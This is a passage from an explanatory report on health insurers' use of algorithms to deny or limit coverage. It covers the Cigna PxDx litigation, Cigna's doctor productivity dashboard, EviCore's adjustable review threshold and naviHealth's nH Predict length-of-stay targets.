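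The three plaintiffs would have struggled to rebut Kessel. One of their theories was that Cigna often fails to disclose its use of PxDx, in which case a missing letter is weak evidence. But any evidence for that theory is in Cigna's records, and the two sides in California started exchanging documents only after the ruling. Drozd gave the plaintiffs 21 days to revise their complaint, and they chose not to.

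The plaintiffs alleged that Rentsch's 2016 denial letter did indicate that PxDx had reviewed his claim, but that he knew nothing about the system until he read ProPublica's article in 2023. His plan allowed three years to sue for benefits, and California law allowed four for unfair competition. Drozd decided that, given the letter, Rentsch had no good excuse for missing these deadlines. His fiduciary claim survived because ERISA gives plaintiffs up to six years to sue for a breach of duty unless they actually knew of it sooner, and receiving the letter did not prove that he did.

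About a month later, Cigna denied that it had sent Rentsch the letter about a spinal injection. It admitted sending another in October 2016, about a drug test it had refused to cover after a PxDx review. Rentsch might have missed the deadlines anyway, but it is odd that a letter Cigna says it never sent counted against him.

Abbas's case suggests how hard it is for a patient to tell which claims went through PxDx. Cigna admits that it used PxDx on services he received in February and April 2023, and that it denied coverage for some of them. It denies using the system on a CT scan from around May. Kessel does not mention the letters naming PxDx, and the name would mean little to a patient who had never heard of it.

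Clarkson Law Firm, which represents the plaintiffs, alleges that Cigna deliberately left PxDx out of its policies. Cigna denies this and says it had no duty to disclose the information the plaintiffs say was missing. It argues that its letters gave patients everything they needed, including the specific reason for the denial, the relevant coverage policy and instructions for appealing. Those details help a patient show that a test was necessary, but they don't help the patient find out whether a doctor considered their case, which is what the lawsuits depend on.

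### Cigna's defense

In its response to the complaint, Cigna lists 41 defenses and again denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", calling it a "claim review process". The label might matter a little, since Drozd's main ruling was about letting an algorithm decide. But the plan language, as the plaintiffs quote it, promises a decision by a medical director, so the label hardly matters if no director made one.

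Cigna gave a fuller account in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), in which both sides summarized their cases for the judge. According to Cigna, a medical director who receives a claim from PxDx reviews the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information, and can then approve the denial. Cigna argues that directors could do this efficiently because the policies already reflect current medical research.

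Such policies may well be enough to decide ordinary claims. But the information Cigna lists does not explicitly include the patient's medical record, and without that record a doctor would probably miss a patient like van Terheyden.

Cigna told the court that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over evidence, will show this. It had not disputed the figure in its earlier public replies, and it did not give the court a different one. If Cigna has records of how long its doctors spent, they could show whether the figure is accurate.

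In its defense, Cigna also cited a line from ProPublica's article that described PxDx as a cheap way to find claims the company "had a right to deny". The reporters were relaying Muney's view, and the plaintiffs dispute that Cigna had that right. If the plan required a doctor's decision, Cigna had no right to deny a claim without one, even if a careful doctor would also have denied it.

Cigna further argues that many plans require members to appeal before they sue. In the *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the plaintiffs answered that this requirement does not apply when an insurer has broken ERISA's claims rules, and that Kisting-Leung's and Bredlow's own appeals showed that appealing was futile. Drozd did not rule on the point. Cigna says its medical directors can and do reverse PxDx denials when an appeal shows that a service was necessary. That may be so,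 but the plaintiffs object to the initial denials, which they say were issued without anyone deciding their claims.

### Can the members sue together?

Few people would hire a lawyer over a $350 blood test, so the cases matter little unless the courts allow class actions. The plaintiffs must show that the members' claims have enough in common for one court to decide them together. They argue that Cigna applied the same process to everyone and made no individual medical judgments.

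Cigna says the reasons for denial differ by service and by claim. Some members appealed and others did not, and patients who saw doctors outside Cigna's network were more likely to receive a bill. These differences matter most when plaintiffs seek money, and much less when they seek an injunction.

Other plaintiffs have failed to win class status against Cigna. Seyfarth's *18th Annual Workplace Class Action Report* (2022) describes a Connecticut case in which members accused the company of overcharging for prescription drugs. The judge refused to certify a class in 2021 because the wording of thousands of health plans differed, and that wording determined whether a member was injured. Becker's *Cigna beats class-action bid alleging it overcharged for medical equipment* reports a similar result in a 2017 suit. The judge in that case reasoned that Cigna's conduct might be permissible for some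 members but not for others.

The PxDx plaintiffs may be in a better position, because their main argument requires the plans to share only one promise, that a medical director decides medical necessity. If nearly all the plans contain that promise, the court can decide once whether using PxDx broke it. If many plans lack it, the case could end as the drug-pricing suit did. Losing the benefits claim may even help the plaintiffs, because the court will not have to decide whether each test was necessary.

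How the doctors handled claims also affects class status. Evidence that they considered each claim separately would support Cigna's argument that the cases are too different to combine, and would seriously weaken those cases on the merits. Evidence that they clicked through claims in batches would help the plaintiffs on both class status and the merits.

Two named plaintiffs remain. Abbas left the case on August 12, 2026, under a *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), which both sides signed and which gives no reason. Dababneh is now the only named plaintiff with a California claim. Cigna did not challenge her standing in 2024, but it has not admitted using PxDx on her insurance claims. It has admitted using PxDx on those of Rentsch, who can pursue only the fiduciary claim.

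### Two million pages and a class brief

The Connecticut case raises much the same issues under ERISA and state unfair-competition law. According to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023), Cigna had asked the court to dismiss the case by March 2024, calling the ProPublica article "misleading". No ruling on that request appears to be public as of early December 2026. The two sides nevertheless began exchanging evidence in March 2024, more than a year before the parties in California did.

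The parties in California agreed to search the same employees' files, with the same search terms, as in the Connecticut case. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Its witnesses testify only once for both cases. A company representative had testified in April, followed by seven other Cigna witnesses, and the parties had scheduled a second representative's testimony for October 13 to 15.

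Such evidence usually stays private until one side files it with the court, so the plaintiffs' request for class status could give the public its first look at how Cigna's doctors worked, including how often they overruled the software. The parties proposed October 29, 2026, as the deadline for that brief. It is unclear whether the plaintiffs met that deadline, and no details of the brief appear to have become public by early December.

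Under the same proposal, Cigna would respond by January 11, 2027, and the plaintiffs would reply by March 15. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027. The parties did not ask to move that date, although the judge must first decide whether to certify a class.

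## Time targets for Cigna's doctors and EviCore's adjustable threshold

The PxDx lawsuits concern doctors who allegedly denied cheap tests without opening a file. For surgery, expensive drugs and hospital stays, Cigna's medical directors did receive a file and a nurse's recommendation, and the company tracked how quickly they worked. Debby Day, who reviewed such cases for more than 16 years, says the pace left too little time to do the job properly. EviCore, a review company that Cigna owns, reportedly influenced denials earlier in the process by adjusting how many requests reached a reviewer.

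### The productivity dashboard

Day joined Cigna in 2005. She told Rucker and Armstrong (*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, 2024) that she had no objection to refusing care. Early on, she noticed that some doctors were prescribing intravenous immunoglobulin, an expensive immune treatment, where it made no medical sense, and she wrote Cigna's policy on when to cover it. She says the policy saved millions of dollars and that Cigna rewarded her with bonuses and stock options.

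According to Day, Cigna began to put more weight on speed in 2019. It sent more than 70 medical directors a monthly spreadsheet, which one of her managers called the "productivity dashboard", and each doctor could see everyone else's figures. The dashboard listed a handle time for each type of case. In early 2022 this was four minutes for a prior authorization, four and a half for a hospital discharge decision, and two to five for most drug requests. Four minutes is 200 times as long as the average PxDx denial reportedly took, but the cases on the dashboard were harder, and nurses had not approved them themselves.

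The dashboard also gave each doctor a percentage score. Cigna would not explain how it calculated the score, so the reporters looked for a formula that fitted the numbers:

score = (cases handled × handle time for that type of case) ÷ time worked

For a doctor who handles several types of case, the formula adds the products before dividing. It reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors and was within one or two percentage points for all but one of the rest. Cigna replied that the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate and that the formula might be too, but it would not say what was wrong with either. A mistaken formula would be unlikely to match so many scores.

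The table applies the formula to a doctor who spends an entire eight-hour day on prior authorizations. Fifteen minutes is the assumed time for reading a medical record and checking it against the coverage policy.

| Average time per case | Cases per day | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 120 | 100% |
| 5 minutes 43 seconds | 84 | 70% |
| 15 minutes | 32 | 27% |

Cigna denies that this was a productivity score. It says the handle time was the average its doctors took, while Day and others understood it as a maximum. It also says the score showed how much of the day a doctor spent on medical judgment rather than meetings or training. The formula fits that description if every doctor takes the average time on each case. But a doctor who took 15 minutes per case and never went to a meeting would appear to spend only 27% of the day on medical judgment. Some doctors scored above 100%, which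 is impossible for a share of the working day. Doctors could also raise their scores by working faster.

Cigna told the reporters that it did not use the dashboard to evaluate performance, but also said managers might use the metric to discuss a doctor who was "a significant outlier". In 2019, Day's boss told her by email that transaction volume, a dashboard metric similar to the score, was a factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards. Cigna says doctors' pay does not depend on denials or handle time. Handle time may not have affected pay directly, but the email suggests that a closely related measure did.

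### Why a ready-made draft favors denial

A nurse who recommended a denial also prepared the wording to justify it. Day says a doctor only had to paste in that wording and move on, and that people at Cigna called this "click and close". Another former medical director used the same phrase and said denying a request was far quicker than approving it. To approve, the doctor had to disagree with the nurse, which presumably meant finding a reason in the record.

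Cigna said it was unaware of the term and did not allow its doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation. It also argued that a doctor in a hurry would approve everything, because a denial can involve more clinical data, a senior colleague's opinion, a letter and a call to the treating doctor. That is probably true of a conscientious denial, but a hurried doctor with a finished draft can skip most of those steps, and one who approved every case that nurses had flagged would presumably attract attention. A speed target therefore favors the answer already drafted, which in these cases was often a denial.

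The target also limits how many drafts a doctor can check. If a doctor signs most cases after one minute and spends fifteen on any that look doubtful, getting through 120 cases in eight hours leaves time to look closely at about 25, or one in five. At 84 cases a day, it is about 28, or one in three. The doctor would also have to pick out the doubtful cases from the nurses' summaries, which may themselves contain the mistakes.

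Day describes several mistakes of this kind, made after Cigna had moved much of the nursing work to the Philippines. In one case, a nurse recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck as unnecessary, but the patient had injured a hip and needed the scan. In another, the file for a newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation named the mother as the patient. Day also handled an appeal over a test that Cigna had judged unnecessary for someone with a sexually transmitted disease, and found that the patient had toenail fungus. Someone had to compare the summary with the record to catch these errors, but that did not take rare expertise. A doctor who read only the draft about the neck would have seen a sensible reason to deny the scan.

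Nobody outside Cigna knows how typical these cases were. Day says she and others asked how often appeals overturned the medical directors' decisions, a rough measure of quality, but got no answer. Cigna now publishes totals in some states. Its *Statistics Report for Prior Authorization* for Indiana shows that it refused 2,410 of 7,963 requests in 2025, or 30%. Only about 7% of those denials led to an appeal, but 60% of the appeals succeeded. The report shows how many days patients waited for a decision, but not how many minutes a doctor spent on it. Cigna's Arkansas report for early 2026 lists the reason for refusing a weight-loss operation as "MEDICAL DIRECTOR DECISION", which reveals even less about how the company decides.

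### Day's performance plan

In October 2020 Day was on a performance improvement plan that required a score of at least 70%, and Cigna warned that it could fire her if she failed. The target was slightly below the median score among her colleagues. If handle times were the same then as in 2022, the target allowed her a little under six minutes for each prior authorization, and less on days with meetings.

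Day refused to change how she worked. In December she appealed to human resources, where an employee wrote that her supervisor appreciated her attention to detail but had "metrics in place that he must hold everyone to". In a phone call that Day recorded, the supervisor said nobody was asking her not to do quality work, then said they had to raise her productivity and did not have much time. She took several months of partial leave in 2021 while suffering from depression. On the January 2022 dashboard, a third of her peers scored lower than she did. She retired late that spring.

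Cigna calls Day a "disgruntled former employee" whose view does not represent its other medical directors. It says the plan was meant to help her meet basic standards and that an internal review of her complaint found no wrongdoing. She may well be disgruntled, but emails, the recording and the plan itself clearly document the pressure on her. Two other former medical directors, whom the reporters found without her help, also said the dashboard made clear that Cigna valued speed. The evidence that speed caused wrongful denials is weaker because it rests largely on Day's memory of individual cases, though a colleague's email also called the overseas nurses' reports "messes".

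Insurers have good reasons to measure pace. Cigna points out that many requests are urgent, and a slow reviewer keeps patients waiting. The company would need almost four times as many doctors if each case took fifteen minutes instead of four. But a company can also measure how often its doctors are wrong, which is what Day was asking for. The pharmacy chain Walgreens went further in 2022 and dropped speed from its pharmacists' performance reviews, after some people alleged that it could lead to dangerous mistakes. Cigna told the reporters that the dashboard had caused "inadvertent confusion" and that it was reassessing its use.

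### How EviCore's threshold works

Cigna took over EviCore in 2018. More than 100 insurers, including Cigna's competitors UnitedHealthcare and Aetna, hire the company to review requests for specialized care such as scans, cancer treatment and heart procedures. Its reviews cover about 100 million people. Miller, Rucker and Armstrong (2024) reported in *Inside the Company Helping America’s Biggest Health Insurers Deny Coverage for Treatments* that EviCore can raise or lower its denials by changing a software setting that some insiders call "the dial".

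A doctor's office enters the details of a request, and an algorithm estimates the chance that EviCore would approve it. If the estimate is above a threshold, the software approves the request immediately. If not, nurses and doctors compare the request with EviCore's guidelines. The software cannot deny anything, and only a doctor can issue a final denial. But EviCore chooses the threshold. If it raises the threshold from 75% to 95%, a request with an estimate of 85% no longer gets immediate approval and goes to human review, where it may be denied.

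Suppose EviCore receives 1,000 requests with these scores, and the scores correctly predict what reviewers will decide:

| Score | Requests | Denials if people review them all |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 500 | 15 |
| 85% | 300 | 45 |
| 60% | 200 | 80 |

At a threshold of 75%, people review only the 200 requests with the lowest scores and deny 80. At 95%, they review 500 and deny 125. The overall denial rate rises from 8% to 12.5%, even though a person reviews every denial and no reviewer has become stricter. EviCore salespeople have boasted of a 15% increase in denials. In this example, only 80 extra reviews of requests in the middle group would produce that increase.

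If the reviewers are right, the 45 extra denials prevent unnecessary treatments that the software would have approved. A former EviCore account executive similarly said that people can notice gray areas that an algorithm might miss. Dave Jones, the former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that arbitrarily changing the number of manual reviews did not appear to violate any standards.

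The reported reasons for moving the threshold are harder to defend. Former employees said EviCore moved it when it was not saving clients enough to justify its contracts, sometimes without telling the clients. When doctors or employers complained about too many rejections, insurers could ask for more approvals, and EviCore would adjust the software. Two patients with identical records could therefore get different answers because their insurers had different arrangements, or because one applied when savings were low. One former employee said that Aetna and Cigna had requested "high touch" plans, which sent more cases to reviewers. Aetna did not directly address this claim but said it never automates medical necessity denials, and Cigna did not respond to it.

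Five former employees described the adjustable threshold, and almost everyone the reporters interviewed asked for anonymity. A Cigna spokesperson, replying for EviCore, said it used algorithms in some programs "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care" and to reduce paperwork for doctors. The spokesperson also said the teams working on algorithms and contracts operate separately from the reviewers. ProPublica printed no denial that EviCore can move the threshold. Separating the teams may protect reviewers from pressure to deny more, but a higher threshold would increase denials even if the reviewers didn't know about it.

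### What happens after the software refers a case

Whether the additional denials are justified depends on the quality of the reviews. If reviewers wrongly denied 5% of the requests they saw, increasing reviews from 200 to 500 would raise mistaken denials from 10 to 25.

Gail Miller, a specialist in high-risk pregnancy, joined EviCore in 2018. She said her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour, or one every four minutes, and that she often reviewed requests from doctors outside her specialty. She quit after nine months, convinced that the company cared more about saving money than about safe care. EviCore said its clinical staff had high satisfaction and retention. EviCore's *Extended Clinical Solutions Case Study* (2026), a sales document, advertises reviewers in more than 80 specialties for cases where "generalist reviews and standard criteria fall short". Although the document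 promotes an additional service, it supports Miller's concern about reviewing outside one's field.

Longer reviews would not correct a bad guideline. A 2018 federal audit found that EviCore had contributed to inappropriate denials for 30 patients insured by Health Care Service Corporation because it had not kept its cancer guidelines up to date. EviCore then retrained its staff, and says it routinely updates its guidelines using peer-reviewed studies and advice from professional societies. Medical societies have continued to complain, although a doctor who chairs a committee of the American Society for Radiation Oncology said the company had generally made a good-faith effort to respond.

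EviCore says the most common reason for a denial is that the treating doctor left out necessary information. If so, a higher threshold partly penalizes poor paperwork, since a lower threshold would let some of the same incomplete requests through. The doctor may not always be at fault. A lawsuit against Carelon, EviCore's largest competitor, alleged that the company set its fax machines to accept only five to ten pages and then denied longer requests for insufficient documentation. Carelon denied the allegations and settled for $13 million in 2022 without admitting fault.

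In late 2021, Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old maintenance worker in Ohio, was short of breath, and an ultrasound showed that his heart was pumping poorly. His doctor requested approval to examine his arteries with a catheter, which typically costs around $3,500. EviCore refused twice, then approved a stress test, which costs about $315. Cupp had the test on March 2, 2022, and died of cardiac arrest the next night. ProPublica consulted four cardiology experts, three of whom considered the catheter procedure appropriate, while the fourth would have chosen the stress test.

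A request like Cupp's could plausibly receive a middling score, and the threshold would then determine whether a reviewer saw it. Nobody outside EviCore knows what score his request received or how long the reviewers spent on it, and the company declined to discuss it even though his daughter offered to waive his privacy rights. She sued EviCore and UnitedHealthcare, but her lawyer later dropped both companies from the suit. Because Cupp had an employer-funded plan, a successful suit would have cost them at most the price of the treatment.

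An examiner who reads individual files would have trouble detecting a change in the threshold, because each denial could have been properly reviewed. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Market Conduct Report of eviCore healthcare MSI, LLC* (2024) covers an examination of 196 files from 2021. Examiners found two denials that no appropriate clinical peer had reviewed, and an appeal that went back to the doctor who had made the original decision. Another 77 denials did not mention the 120-day window for external review. EviCore admitted the violations and paid $16,000. The published findings do not mention the scoring software.

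### Contracts that reward savings

EviCore tells insurers to expect to spend three dollars less on medical care and other costs for each dollar they pay the company. Some clients pay a flat rate for reviews. EviCore then earns nothing directly from a denial, but it may lose the contract if it cannot show enough savings.

Under a risk contract, EviCore takes responsibility for paying the claims. ProPublica gives the example of an insurer that spends $10 million a year on MRI scans. If EviCore reduces that to $9 million, it can keep the remaining $1 million, or in some cases share it with the insurer. Refusing a $1,000 scan could earn it up to $1,000. A former executive said profit margins were far higher on these contracts. Jones saw no apparent violation in changing the number of reviews but found this kind of payment troubling, because the law requires an objective evaluation of each request.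 Medicare's WISeR model, which pays vendors a share of the spending they prevent, raises similar concerns.

EviCore says savings are a natural result of better care and less waste. Insurers cite studies finding that 20% to 45% of some treatments are wasteful or ineffective. If that applies to the care EviCore reviews, refusing one request in five might not be excessive, provided the reviewers refuse the right ones. But under a risk contract, EviCore earns as much from refusing a useful scan as from refusing a useless one, at least until the patient needs more expensive care that EviCore also has to cover.

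### What the denial rates can show

The Arkansas Code (2020) requires review companies to publish statistics on approvals and denials. ProPublica calculated from EviCore's data that the company had fully or partly refused almost 20% of requests in Arkansas since 2021. The figure for Medicare Advantage plans was about 7% in 2022.

That comparison probably makes EviCore look more unusual than it is, since it handles expensive and specialized procedures. Other private-plan figures are closer to its own or higher. Cigna's 30% in Indiana is one example, and Cigna also refused 27% of standard requests in its federal marketplace plans in 2025. Aetna publishes separate figures for EviCore's work in Illinois, in Aetna's *Illinois 2022 eviCore Prior Authorization Statistics*, Aetna's *IL 2023 Evicore Prior Authorization Statistics* and Aetna's *2024 IL Prior Authorization Medical Statistics* (2026):

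| Year | Requests | Denied | Denial rate | Appeals decided | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,739 | 1,041 | 18% | 37 | 22 |
| 2023 | 6,664 | 1,490 | 22% | 28 | 10 |
| 2024 | 7,465 | 1,486 | 20% | 31 | 11 |

Over the three years, appeals were decided for only about 2% of denials, and nearly half of those appeals succeeded. Aetna attributes more than 99% of the denials to medical necessity. If missing information is the most common reason, as EviCore says, the company may be counting requests with too little documentation as medically unnecessary. A patient could not tell from that label whether a doctor had judged the scan unnecessary or was still waiting for records.

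These rates do not show whether EviCore moved the threshold. The increase in 2023 could just as well have come from different requests or stricter guidelines. To find out, a regulator would need to know the threshold in each period and the share of requests the software approved automatically.

Denial rates also exclude the requests that doctors stop making. In 2019 EviCore told Vermont's Medicaid program that radiology requests had fallen by 16%, and cardiology requests by 38% in a little over a year. An EviCore executive has called this the "sentinel effect", in which doctors make fewer inappropriate requests once they know someone is checking. Doctors say that colleagues also give up on legitimate requests because the process is so difficult. Both explanations may be partly right, but if a doctor never makes a request, there is no denial to appeal. Vermont said it did not believe that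 EviCore had made unfair or unsound recommendations. It later ended the contract because it stopped requiring prior authorization for advanced scans under Medicaid.

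## UnitedHealth and nH Predict: a predicted discharge date used as a staff target

Cigna reportedly set targets for how fast its doctors worked, while naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, reportedly set one for how long patients stayed in care. NaviHealth manages nursing-home and rehabilitation care for Medicare Advantage insurers, and its software, nH Predict, estimates how long each patient will need to stay. According to internal documents, the company expected employees to keep their patients' stays within 1% of those estimates.

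Critics of PxDx say doctors signed denials without looking at the patient's file. NaviHealth's employees looked at the files and often spoke to the patients, but some say they risked their jobs if they disagreed with nH Predict. UnitedHealth says the tool guides care planning and does not decide coverage. Most of the public evidence comes from Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT, whose four 2023 stories appear on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

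### NaviHealth's origins

Traditional, government-run Medicare typically pays for up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay. For decades, nursing homes made large profits by keeping patients as long as possible. In the Marketplace interview *When a senior is ill, can an algorithm decide length of care?* (2024), Ross acknowledged that some of this care was wasteful and that insurers wanted a way to fight back.

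Tom Scully, who ran Medicare under President George W. Bush, saw a business opportunity in this. He paid $6 million for SeniorMetrix, a small analytics company, and renamed it naviHealth. It offered to manage patients' care for the first 60 to 90 days after they left the hospital, in return for a share of the savings. Scully sold the company in 2015 for $410 million, and UnitedHealth bought it five years later in a deal valued at $2.5 billion. By 2023 naviHealth worked for UnitedHealthcare (the group's insurance arm), Humana and many regional insurers, whose plans covered about half of all Medicare Advantage members.

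### What the software takes in and produces

A naviHealth care coordinator, often a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, other medical problems, age and living situation. The coordinator also answers questions such as whether the patient can eat with a spoon, read a newspaper or get to the toilet. The software looks for similar patients in a database of 6 million. It produces a six-page report with an assessment of the patient's mobility and cognition, the hours of therapy the patient will probably need, an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date.

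Ross and Herman persuaded employees to demonstrate the tool on real patients, with the names hidden, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*. STAT describes one patient, a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing. Within minutes the software estimated he would need 17 days. His coordinator, who had used the tool for several years, doubted the estimate.

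Outsiders cannot check such an estimate. NaviHealth says the database draws on years of reports from providers, but it has not disclosed exactly whose records are included and could not point to any peer-reviewed study of the tool's accuracy. Even a good estimate would be an average, so many patients would need longer. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, also points out that the length of a stay depends on recovery, whether patients have family to help them, and whether they can afford to stay. If the database includes people who left when their insurer stopped paying, earlier denials would make later predicted stays shorter.

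### Frances Walter's seventeenth day

Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin, was in a nursing home in June 2019 with a shattered left shoulder. She lived alone and was allergic to pain medicine. Her insurer was Security Health Plan, not UnitedHealthcare, but naviHealth managed her stay. UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth. STAT obtained records that show how her coverage ended.

The software predicted that Walter would stay 16.6 days. During such a stay, the care coordinator collects the medical records, follows the patient's progress and either presses for more time or recommends that payment stop. A medical director makes the final decision. Two days before Walter's denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the estimate when he or she asserted that Walter had recovered enough that she no longer met Medicare's coverage criteria. The insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. According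 to her medical notes, her pain was at the top of the scale, and she could not dress, use the bathroom or push a walker without help.

Patients learn of such a decision from a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, which gives the date payment will end. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care for Medicare Advantage Patients* compares notices that two insurers sent to different patients and finds identical passages. Both notices mention a review by the plan's medical director but omit the director's name and specialty. Neither mentions the health problems that would have made it hard for the patient to manage at home.

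The patient can appeal quickly to an outside contractor that settles these disputes for Medicare. If that appeal fails, further appeals can take months, and a patient who stays in the nursing home may have to pay in the meantime. Walter spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid. More than a year later, a judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of care.

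Dolores Millam, who had a UnitedHealthcare plan, went through something similar in August 2020. Her doctor had told her to keep her weight off a broken leg for at least six weeks, but the software predicted a stay of 15 days. UnitedHealthcare ended payment a couple of days after the predicted date, when staff were still moving her with a mechanical lift. The outside contractor agreed with UnitedHealthcare, but in November a judge ordered full payment. By then her bill had reached almost $40,000.

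Some patients lose even before a judge. Judith Sullivan, another UnitedHealthcare member, could walk only a few feet with help when her coverage ended in March 2023. Her medical team agreed that she was not ready to leave and treated her for 18 more days. She lost two appeals, and then a judge also sided with the insurer. Her bill was $10,406.

### Another notice after a successful appeal

A patient who wins the fast appeal may gain only a few days. One former coordinator told STAT that a supervisor directed her to request updated medical records as soon as a patient won, so that naviHealth could restart its review. She said another denial nearly always followed.

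Gary Bent, a retired physics professor with a UnitedHealthcare plan, needed rehabilitation after brain surgery. In July 2022 his wife won two appeals against naviHealth's attempts to end payment for his nursing home stay. A third denial came a few days after the second victory, and she lost that appeal. He went home with a fever, and the next morning he did not recognize her. He then spent three weeks in the hospital with bacterial meningitis. It is unclear whether a longer stay would have prevented this, but nursing home staff might have noticed the fever before he left.

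NaviHealth says it may issue another denial because something has changed, such as a new ramp at the patient's home, or because it disagrees with the contractor's ruling. The first reason is fair, since a patient who needs care one week may not need it the next. The second means that a patient who wins may soon have to argue the same facts again.

A patient with a strong case can still lose coverage if the denials keep coming. Suppose a patient has an 80% chance of winning each appeal, and each win adds four days. The chance of winning three in a row is about 51%. Walter needed more than three weeks beyond her cutoff, which would have taken six wins in a row, a chance of about 26%. A patient with an obvious need would probably do better, because the contractor should find the same facts persuasive each time, but someone would still have to file six appeals while the patient is ill.

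### Documents, messages and former staff

The strongest evidence for the targets is in internal documents. In 2022 naviHealth told care coordinators to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the predicted days. In one coordinator's 2023 goals, the limit was tightened to "<1% overall". A presentation to a larger group of employees listed the same target and tracked the group's monthly results. The group met the target early in the year and missed it in the summer.

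A training document, updated soon after UnitedHealth bought NaviHealth, instructed coordinators to discuss the tentative discharge date on their first visit and again a day or two before a denial. If a nurse argued that a patient was unsafe to leave, the coordinator was to reply, in part, that the prediction already accounted for the severity of the patient's condition. The document suggested asking, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth says this was meant to draw out evidence from the nursing home, but it still left the nursing home to prove the prediction wrong.

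STAT also read internal messages from 2021. Employees in at least two states complained in them that medical directors were ending payment for patients whom the employees had marked as not ready to leave. Two of those patients still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor said that one medical director "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". If so, some of these reviews, like the PxDx denials, were done without reading the full file, in addition to the pressure to agree. A senior manager said naviHealth was unaware of the complaints and trained its medical directors to read every document in a case.

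The evidence about discipline comes mostly from former employees. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, was the only former coordinator in the November 2023 story to give her name. NaviHealth fired her that spring for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late. She blamed the late filing on her caseload. Her account supports those of two anonymous colleagues, who also said that missing the target could lead to discipline.

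All three said that naviHealth refused most of their requests to extend a stay. In one case, a 78-year-old man could not climb the stairs in his home after knee surgery. A manager told Lynch to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down them on his bottom. Lynch conceded that Medicare's rules did not seem to support a longer stay for him, so some of these refusals may have been correct.

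### What a 1% target allows

naviHealth applied the target to all of a coordinator's patients together, comparing the total days the software predicted with the total days they stayed. If the software predicted 100 days for ten patients, a 1% target let them stay 101 days between them. On a single 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours and 3% is about twelve, and nobody could plan a discharge that precisely.

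One coordinator had 27 patients. If the software predicted 17 days for each, the predicted stays would total 459 days and the margin would be 4.6 days. One patient who needed an extra week would put the coordinator over the target unless others left early. A patient who needed 22 extra days, roughly as Walter did, would use up the margin for about 130 patients.

The margin is also small compared with chance variation. Suppose the predictions are right on average, but the time a patient needs typically differs from the prediction by eight days (the standard deviation). The table shows how often the total would exceed the target by chance if every patient stayed exactly as long as necessary.

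| Group of patients | Predicted days | 1% margin | Typical variation by chance | Chance of missing the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (one caseload) | 459 | 5 days | 42 days | 46% |
| 580 (one coordinator's year) | 9,860 | 99 days | 193 days | 30% |
| 100,000 (a large company) | 1.7 million | 17,000 days | 2,500 days | Almost zero |

NaviHealth's spokesperson said the 1% target was based on company-wide data. The target is reasonable at that scale because differences between patients cancel out. Whether an individual coordinator meets it depends largely on luck, unless the coordinator can influence when patients leave. Good ways to do that include arranging equipment and help at home in advance. When those aren't enough, the coordinator can meet the target only by recommending that payment stop.

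The change from 3% to 1% may have tightened the target less than it appears. The 2023 target included "short stays", in which a patient soon returns to the hospital or chooses to recover at home, while the 2022 document did not mention them. A patient who leaves on day 3 of a predicted 17 offsets 14 extra days among the coordinator's other patients. If the earlier target excluded short stays, a single one in a caseload of 27 would make the 1% target looser than the 3% one. Counting short stays would also mean that a coordinator's figures improved when a patient became ill enough to return to the hospital.

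### UnitedHealth's reply

UnitedHealth says medical directors make all adverse coverage decisions, using Medicare's criteria. NaviHealth describes nH Predict as a guide for families and providers to the care a patient may need, and a spokesperson told KFF Health News that its predictions "are estimates only". The company says it judges employees on many factors. If a coordinator misses the target, supervisors look into the reasons.

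UnitedHealth has taken the same position in a lawsuit over the tool. In written answers from 2025, it stated that about 130 medical directors decide whether to issue notices ending nursing home coverage. The plaintiffs' lawyers attached those answers to *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues, 2026). They respond that care coordinators recommend the notices and that naviHealth evaluates the coordinators on how closely they follow the software.

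Both descriptions could be accurate. A medical director may make the final decision using Medicare's criteria, but the coordinator assembles the records and decides whether to recommend more care. If the target discourages coordinators from asking for an extension, the medical director may never see the best argument for one. The documents STAT described set targets for coordinators, and it is not publicly known whether medical directors had similar ones.

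The targets are hard to reconcile with the company's claim that the tool was used only for planning. A planner would change the discharge date when a patient recovered slowly. Comparing predictions with actual stays can reveal errors in the software, but the former coordinators said that when a stay ran over, supervisors asked what the coordinator could have done differently. Walter's records are more direct evidence against the claim because a medical director cited the prediction as a reason to end her coverage, although that was before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth.

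Several former employees defended the software and objected only to how managers used it. One supported its aim of getting patients home sooner, where most want to be and are less likely to catch infections. UnitedHealth executives reported in 2022 that naviHealth saved more than 20% on each episode of care. Those savings could have come from cutting waste, cutting necessary care, or both.

The dates of the notices could show whether coverage ended based on patients' needs or on the predicted date. If patients' needs vary by about eight days around the estimate, only about one stay in 20 should end on the predicted day. Families and lawyers brought cases like Walter's to reporters because something had gone wrong, so those cases cannot settle the question. UnitedHealth has agreed to give the plaintiffs whatever data it has on the nursing-home notices that naviHealth issued from November 2019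 to October 2025. Anyone who also had the predicted dates could check whether the notices cluster around them.

### Restrictions on admission

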